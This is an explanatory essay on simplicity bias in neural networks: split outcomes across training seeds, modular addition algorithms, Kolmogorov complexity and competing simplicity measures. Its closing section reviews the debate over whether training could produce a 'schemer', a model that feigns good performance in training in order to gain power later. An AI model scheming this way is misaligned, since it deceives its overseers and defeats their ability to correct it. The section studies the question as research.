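The training data also included sentences whose structure favoured one rule or the other. Zhao and colleagues trained 80 networks for each mixture of these sentences. When the share favouring the main-clause rule reached 10%, the average score jumped from near zero to about 80%. Some of the networks in that average scored about 0%, while others scored between 80% and 100%. Even when all these sentences favoured the main-clause rule, some networks learned the other one.

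Larger networks followed a rule more consistently, but they didn't all follow the same one. When 90% of the sentences favoured the main-clause rule, three-layer networks mostly scored around 70%, so they applied neither rule reliably. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, and some scored 0%.

The same kind of split appeared in other tasks. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 networks of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, one group succeeded and another failed, and the share that succeeded grew gradually with size. They also took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion weights, replaced part of it with random weights, and trained it further, repeating this 80 times. When multiple-choice questions made up 10% of the data, one group of models never learned the answer format and scored near zero, while the rest scored at least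 25%, the level of guessing. The training losses of all these models formed a single smooth cluster, so they alone would not have revealed the split.

These counts don't clearly show that networks learn the simpler rule more often. Most of the six-layer networks learned to move the main auxiliary, although moving the first one sounds simpler. Perhaps the main-clause rule was easy for them because they also had to model sentences with clauses inside clauses, and a network that already tracks this structure may need little extra to use it. Marty and colleagues make a similar argument about pretraining, which could make complicated rules easier to learn by teaching a model some of their parts in advance. But unless researchers measure the complexity of both rules beforehand, they can describe whichever rule the network learns as the simpler one.

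Changing the mixture of training sentences or the number of layers also changed the frequencies, even though the two rules stayed the same. Neither the BERT study nor the grammar study estimated how often random weights that fit the data would follow each rule, so we can't tell how much of the preference was already present before training.

Rare outcomes take many more runs to detect reliably. If 64 of 80 networks learn a rule, the true rate is probably within about nine percentage points of 80%. But a rule that networks learn 3% of the time has about a 9% chance of not appearing in any of the 80 runs. McCoy and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with 5,000 recurrent networks in which only a small number succeeded in combining what they had learned in new ways.

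### Clocks and pizzas

Networks can also learn different algorithms for the same function. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studied networks that add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59, a version of the task best known for grokking. The "clock" algorithm arranges the numbers around a circle and adds their angles, which requires multiplication inside the network.

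The "pizza" algorithm instead finds the midpoint between the two numbers. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 3 are at 30° and 90°, so their midpoint lies in the direction of 60°, as does the midpoint of 0 and 4. The numbers 10 and 6 also add up to 4 on a clock, and their midpoint lies at 240°, on the other side of the same line through the centre. A network can therefore find the sum by identifying the line, which ReLU neurons can do easily. The method fails for 11 and 5, which are opposite each other, because their midpoint is the centre. Networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. In one pizza network, a single circle gave 32.8% accuracy and three gave 91.4%.

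Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention from zero, where the network treats both numbers alike, to its normal level. They found pizzas at low strengths and clocks at high ones, and the switch came at a higher strength in wider networks.

Most networks met neither description. A strict test for circular arrangements was passed by 34.31% of one-layer networks, and by 9.95%, 11.55% and 6.08% of those with two, three and four layers. Some of the rest arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left to analyze in detail later. The percentages also depend on the sampled settings, because the attention strength was chosen at random for each run.

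Other researchers doubt that the clock and the pizza are really different. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined groups of neurons in hundreds of networks. Networks with and without normal attention nearly always arranged the pairs of numbers in a disc, as the pizza algorithm does. A network that Zhong and colleagues had published as a clock did the same. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in practice. However, they found a different arrangement, shaped like the surface of a doughnut, in networks that receive the two numbers side by side instead of added together.

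McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that all these networks use one general algorithm. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to numbers close together on its own circle, and combining several circles leaves only one candidate. The number of circles the networks used grew roughly with the logarithm of the number they divided by, as this account predicts.

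The same set of runs can therefore count as one solution, two or many, depending on how detailed the description is. P(f) can't determine which count to use, just as it couldn't for the skull-drawing networks.

### How much does the starting point decide?

When runs with different random seeds learn different rules, the starting weights are an obvious possible cause. In Das and colleagues' image classifiers, trained by SGD with small steps, longer training hardly reduced the effect of the starting weights' scale. The spread in accuracy was almost as large after 5,000 passes through the data as after 300.

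A network with two weights shows how the effect of a starting point can persist through training. Suppose its output is abx and the correct output is x, so any a and b whose product is 1 are correct. Gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant. Starting from a = b = 0.1, it ends at a = b = 1. Starting from a = 2 and b = 0, it ends at about a = 2.06 and b = 0.49. Both networks compute the same function, but their weights depend on where they started, and further training won't change that.

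Weight decay removes this dependence. It shrinks a² − b² by a factor of e^(−2λt), where λ is the strength of the decay and t is the sum of the step sizes. In one set of Das and colleagues' runs, λt was about 0.94 and the accuracy spread was 17.4 percentage points. With decay five times as strong, λt was about 4.7 and the spread fell below one point. In the two-weight network, a² − b² would shrink to about 15% of its starting value in the first case and about 0.01% in the second.

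The noise from small batches also reduces the influence of the starting scale, but slowly when steps are small, because the noise's effect grows with the square of the step size. With batches of 16 images, making the steps ten times larger reduced the spread from 22.8 to 9.7 points. With Adam, the effect grows in direct proportion to the step size, which may explain why the starting scale's influence fades sooner.

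However, a result that doesn't depend on the scale of the starting weights can still depend on the particular random draw. Zhao and colleagues trained their grammar networks with Adam, and the networks still split between two rules. Das and colleagues also measured accuracy on ordinary test images, and the BERT copies show that models can score about the same on that kind of test while following different rules.

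The order of the training examples could matter as much as the starting weights. Zhao and colleagues cite a study by Dodge and colleagues, which found that the two contributed equally to the variation in performance of fine-tuned language models. Training a network from each of ten starting points on each of ten orderings of the same data could separate their effects. If the starting weights determine the rule, the ten runs from each starting point should mostly learn the same one. Repeating the experiment with other learning rates and network sizes would show whether the same rule is still learned most often.

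## Is "simplest" well defined?

In the grammar experiment, nobody had chosen a measure of simplicity beforehand, so either rule could be called simpler. Kolmogorov complexity seems to offer a way to settle such questions, because it is precisely defined and a theorem limits how much its value can depend on the choice of computer.

### The choice of computer

Write K_U(x) for the length of the shortest program that prints the string x on a universal computer U, and K_V(x) for the same length on another universal computer V. The invariance theorem states that there is a constant c, which depends on the two computers but not on x, such that for every x

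|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

The proof uses an interpreter, a program that makes U behave like V. Such a program exists because U is universal. If we put it in front of V's shortest program for x, U prints x. So K_U(x) is at most K_V(x) plus the length of the interpreter. The same argument works with the computers swapped, and c is the length of the longer interpreter.

The constant c can be larger than the complexities we want to compare. Suppose we toss a coin 1,000 times and call the result s. On an ordinary computer U, s almost certainly has no program much shorter than 1,000 bits. Suppose another computer, V, prints s and stops if the first bit of its program is 0. If the first bit is 1, V runs the rest of the program as U would. V can run any of U's programs with one extra bit in front, so it is also universal. But its shortest program for s is one bit long, which makes s simpler on V than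 the 1,000-digit string 010101… A random program starts with 0 half the time, so V prints s with a probability of at least 1/2, compared with roughly 1 in 2^1000 on U.

None of this violates the theorem. An interpreter for V has to contain s, so c is about 1,000.

V is obviously contrived, but allowing only simple computers would not necessarily exclude it, because we would have to choose a computer on which to measure their simplicity. A description of V is long on U, because it includes s, but short on V, where one bit is enough to produce s. Researchers can, however, choose the computer before they see the data, which makes it very unlikely to favour the strings they study.

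On any computer, there are fewer than 2^k programs shorter than k bits, so fewer than 2^k strings can have one. V makes s and its close relatives simple, but no computer can do the same for most strings. The constant also matters less for longer strings, since 1,000 bits is 0.1% of a million bits.

Many of the experiments are far from that limit. A function of seven Boolean inputs takes 128 bits to write out, while an interpreter for one programming language written in another usually takes thousands. We therefore can't use the theorem to decide which of two functions this small is simpler.

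*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether AI systems might hide their aims during training, defines "simplicity realism" as the view that there is one objective simplicity, which the usual measures all track imperfectly. Carlsmith doesn't rule this out, since different measures often agree, but prefers not to assume it.

### Nine measures and one awkward function

In practice, researchers use measures they can calculate or estimate. One of the less familiar measures, the local learning coefficient, comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many settings of the weights give the same function.

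Near a trained solution, the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the lowest shrinks roughly as ε^λ as ε gets smaller, where λ is the local learning coefficient. For a single weight w with loss w², the loss stays below ε as long as w is within √ε of zero, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, w can be anywhere within ε^(1/4) of zero, so λ is 1/4. Making ε 10,000 times smaller then shrinks the region 100-fold for w² but only 10-fold for w⁴. A weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to λ.

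A low λ therefore means that few weights need precise values. Rescaling the layers of a ReLU network can make the same minimum look flat or sharp, but it does not change λ.

The coefficient matters most in Bayesian learning, where each setting of the weights counts in proportion to how well it explains the data. With n examples, the total cost of a solution is about

n × average loss + λ ln n

and solutions with a lower cost get more of the probability. For example, suppose one solution has λ = 10, and another has λ = 50 but an average loss that is lower by 0.1. The second one overtakes after about 3,200 examples. This resembles the compression account, in which more data also justifies a more complicated rule. Gradient descent doesn't have to follow the Bayesian formula, although it may linger where λ is low, because the gradient there is close to zero in many directions.

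Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, propose measuring simplicity by "effective degree". They pick two data points, record the network's output along the straight line between them, and fit a sum of polynomials of increasing degree to it. They then multiply each polynomial's degree by the size of its coefficient, add up the results, and average these sums over many lines. For one line, coefficients of 2 at degree 1 and 1 at degree 3 give a sum of 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5.

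The table compares these measures with those from earlier experiments. Its last column shows how each one rates the parity of n bits.

| Measure | What counts as simple | Where it appears | Parity of n bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed length | An output with repeated stretches | Frequencies of RNA folds and of random networks' functions | Fairly simple once n is large |
| Interface types | A shape that needs few kinds of edge | Tile shapes and protein complexes | Doesn't apply |
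| Rank or number of units | A function that needs few components or neurons | Plateaus during training | One cosine neuron, or about n ReLUs |
| Frequency | An output that varies slowly with the input | Networks learning slow waves before fast ones | As complex as possible |
| Sensitivity | An answer that rarely changes when one bit flips | Wide random ReLU networks | As complex as possible |
| Leap | A target whose terms each add few new inputs | The time SGD needs | As complex as possible |
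| Weight norm | A solution with small weights | The delay in grokking | Depends on the network |
| Polynomial degree | A function close to a straight line | Learning speed on a sphere, and the effective degree | As complex as possible |
| Local learning coefficient | A solution in which few weights need precise values | Bayesian learning | Depends on the network |

Parity has a very short program but is as sensitive as a function can be. If its n inputs are −1 or 1, parity is their product, a polynomial of degree n. If the inputs are 0 or 1, a single neuron can compute parity as the cosine of π times their sum, while a ReLU network can compute it as a zigzag function of the sum with about n bends.

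The compressor detects little of the pattern in short strings. For four inputs, the 16 answers are 0110100110010110, which splits into seven Lempel-Ziv words, the same number as the irregular 16-bit string in the first example. For seven inputs, I count 13 words in the 128 answers, compared with around 20 for a typical string of 128 coin tosses.

Parity is hard to learn by gradient descent, as its high sensitivity, degree and leap would all suggest. But it has a short program, so it would be a counterexample to "networks prefer simple functions" if "simple" meant having a short program. Parity must also be rare among wide random ReLU networks, because they are insensitive to small changes in their input. The simplicity-bias bound allows this.

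The measures also apply to different things. Compressed length describes an output, leap describes a target function, and weight norm and the local learning coefficient describe a particular setting of the weights. Two networks can therefore compute the same function but have different weight norms.

Measures of simplicity can even rank the same networks in opposite orders. Zhang, Li and colleagues trained an image classifier with 27 combinations of settings and measured the gap between training and test accuracy. The gap tended to be larger in networks with a higher effective degree, but smaller in those with larger weights. In one group of fine-tuned CLIP models, those at sharper minima also tended to have smaller gaps.

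### Is the claim circular?

There are so many measures of simplicity that a critic may suspect "simple" just means whatever the method finds. Carlsmith uses "trivial simplicity" for calling something simple because it is probable. In this sense, "the murderer is a man" is simpler than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog", because more suspects fit it. If simplicity means only this, the claim that networks tend to find simple functions can't be false.

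The proof of the simplicity-bias bound assigns short code words to frequent outputs, which can be done for any distribution. Carlsmith worries in a footnote that this makes the result empty.

The code words are useful only to someone who already has the map. If describing the map takes more bits than describing an output, as it did with the random table of +1s and −1s, a short code word doesn't make the output simple. The same problem arises for networks with seven inputs, so for them the case has to rest on experiments.

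This objection applies less to the experiments because they measure complexity independently of frequency. Lempel-Ziv complexity depends only on the string of outputs, so researchers could score every function before sampling any weights. The scores could have turned out to be unrelated to the frequencies, as they were with the random table. Carlsmith also finds these experiments more substantive than the theorem.

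The results from evolution also hold under different measures, since Johnston and colleagues found similar trends in the tile model with several of them. But constant and repetitive things are simple by most measures, so agreement on those cases is a fairly weak test. Parity is a harder case, because it is simple by some measures but not by others.

Some of the other evidence is closer to circular. Marty and colleagues estimated the length of a rule from how easily a network learned it. Zhang, Li and colleagues chose their coefficient weights partly by what worked best, and reported the best correlation among several versions of each measure. Both measures still predict something beyond the data used to calculate them, but a strong correlation is easier to get when researchers can choose among versions. Zhang, Li and colleagues have better evidence from an intervention, in which adding a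 penalty on effective degree to the training loss improved generalisation on images, text and reinforcement learning.

Another reply is to define simplicity relative to an architecture, for example by the number of neurons a given type of network needs to compute a function. This isn't circular if researchers fix the definition before training and use it to predict the order of learning. But it turns one general claim into many, one for each architecture. It also weakens the usual explanation of why simplicity bias helps, because a function that is simple for ReLU networks isn't necessarily common in nature.

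The training procedure matters too. Das and colleagues describe the practical inductive bias as the architecture's initial bias after training has filtered it.

### Designing a different bias

If simplicity depends on the architecture, changing the architecture should change which solutions a network tends to learn. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), Teney, Jiang and colleagues used a program to design the activation function, the rule by which each neuron transforms its input. They defined the function by its values at about 50 points, joined by straight lines, so it could take almost any shape. An inner loop trained a network from new random weights with the activation function fixed. An outer loop then adjusted the activation function to reduce the error on held-out examples.

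They measured the complexity of a trained network by its total variation, which adds up the sizes of the rises and falls in its output along a line between two training examples. An output that goes 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, while one that climbs steadily from 0 to 1 has a total variation of 1.

The search found little to improve for image classification. Starting from a ReLU, it arrived at a curve very like GELU, which engineers already use. But when a network had to predict the label as a number instead of choosing among ten classes, learned activations clearly improved accuracy, and the more accurate networks tended to compute more complex functions.

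Learned activations also helped on 16 tabular datasets, with columns such as dates and categories. Ordinary ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees on these, and learned activations closed the gap. The best level of complexity varied between datasets.

The activation could also change which feature a network used. In one test, each training image combined a handwritten digit with a small photograph, and either was enough to identify the label. A ReLU network relied on the digit and did no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. An activation designed for the photographs shifted the network towards them, although with enough training the network still came to rely mainly on the digit. The researchers needed images in which only the photograph was informative to design that activation, so the method can't identify the shortcut on its own.

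The search produced wave-shaped activation functions for modular addition. Networks using them learned about ten times faster than networks using ReLU, and the delay before generalization seen in grokking almost disappeared. One activation function designed jointly for 22 such tasks scored an average of 61.5% relative to the best result on each task, compared with 19.9% for ReLU.

Wave-shaped neurons make repeating functions easy to build, so a function that is complex for a ReLU network can be simple for a network with these neurons. This fits the view that simplicity depends on the architecture. But total variation measures complexity the same way for both kinds of network, and by that measure the better networks were often more complex. A bias towards smooth functions is therefore not always best.

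Complexity didn't fully explain accuracy, either. On photographs of house numbers, ReLU networks and networks with learned activations reached different accuracies at the same total variation. The experiments also used small networks, and the search tuned each activation to its task, an advantage ReLU didn't have.

### Are hidden aims simpler, or just more numerous?

The choice of measure matters in a dispute about AI safety. Carlsmith asks whether training could produce a "schemer", a model that performs well in training as a way of gaining power later. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins. A model that wants gold coins will do well, but so will one that wants paperclips, if it understands that it is in training and expects that doing well will let it pursue paperclips later. Almost any long-term goal could motivate this, so there seem to be more schemers than non-schemers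 among the models that score highly. The strict form of this "counting argument" concludes that training will probably produce a schemer.

That conclusion holds only if training is about equally likely to pick each of the models counted, which Carlsmith doubts. Even if there were 2^100 schemer goals for every alternative, 100 training steps that each halved the options could cancel the imbalance, and a large training run has far more steps. Carlsmith relies on a looser argument that scheming deserves substantial weight because it could arise in many ways, unless there is a reason to expect something else. He estimates the probability of scheming at about 25% for a capable, goal-directed model trained with standard methods.

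Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope rejected both versions in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) and suggested a probability of perhaps 0.1%. They point out that the same reasoning would predict that networks never generalise. One of their examples is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 sums. The number of functions that fit those sums has more than 430 million digits, and almost all of these functions are wrong on most other sums.

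In the comments, the safety researcher Evan Hubinger and others replied that we should count programs, or settings of the weights, instead of functions. A short program leaves the remaining bits free, and each way of filling them counts as a separate program, as with the 100-bit genotype. Storing the answers to 992 sums takes about 14,000 bits, while a program for addition needs far fewer. Programs that add therefore outnumber all the programs that store the answers, and this count correctly predicts that the network will generalise.

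This makes counting defensible as a method, but the argument for scheming then needs a new premise, that schemers take up more of the high-scoring weight settings. Nobody knows how to estimate that share for a large model. Even with an estimate, training might not find solutions in proportion to their shares, since gradient descent and random sampling can end on different solutions.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses a puzzle about circles to show how much depends on what we count. We draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the edge, and then a random chord, which is a line between two points on the edge. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle is undefined until we say how to pick the chord. It is 1/3 if we pick both ends at random on the edge, 1/2 if we pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at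 a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if we pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle.

One commenter on the post argues that friendly goals would take up a tiny share of almost any space we might choose. The post's author responds with an example from biology. Very few of the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would also give it legs, but evolution produced legs without much difficulty. We can't infer much from a small share of the space of possibilities until we know how selection works.

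Simplicity might also favor schemers. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, so training could give it the simplest one, while a helpful model may need a complicated one. Carlsmith argues that any capable model has to understand ideas such as honesty, so a simpler goal saves only the parameters needed to point to one concept instead of another. Picking out one of 2^50 concepts takes about 50 bits, which is one twenty-billionth of a model with a trillion parameters if each bit takes one parameter. Carlsmith thinks the extra planning that scheming requires probably outweighs this saving.

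But whether 50 bits is a small amount depends on how simplicity affects training. Fifty bits is a negligible share of the model's capacity, but if each extra bit halves the probability of a solution, as in the coding theorem, 50 extra bits make it about 10^15 times less likely. The simplicity argument for scheming works only if something like this halving holds for descriptions of goals. Carlsmith doesn't assume that it does, and the experiments with random networks measured the complexity of outputs, not of goals.

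Belrose and Pope object that "simple" may be another word for "likely", in which case our intuitions about simplicity can't tell us which models are likely. They also think networks' known biases count against scheming. Networks favour low-frequency functions, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it could escape. In a later comment, Belrose doubts that networks' simplicity bias has anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity.

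The point about frequencies depends on a separate assumption that a bias measured on pixels or bits also applies to the concepts a large model works with. A language model can respond very differently to two sentences that differ only by the word "not". This change is sharp if we compare the sentences letter by letter, but it may be gradual if we compare their meanings.

Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* points out that quite different motivations would all produce behaviour that reinforcement learning favours, so the reward can't single one out either.

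A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay cites some evidence from a much simpler system. Langosco and colleagues trained a network on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the network learned to go right instead of going to the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training games was enough to fix this, although an enormous number of stranger rules would also have fitted those games. The result counts against the idea that training picks evenly among all the rules that fit. It is weak evidence about scheming, because this network didn't understand that it was in training.
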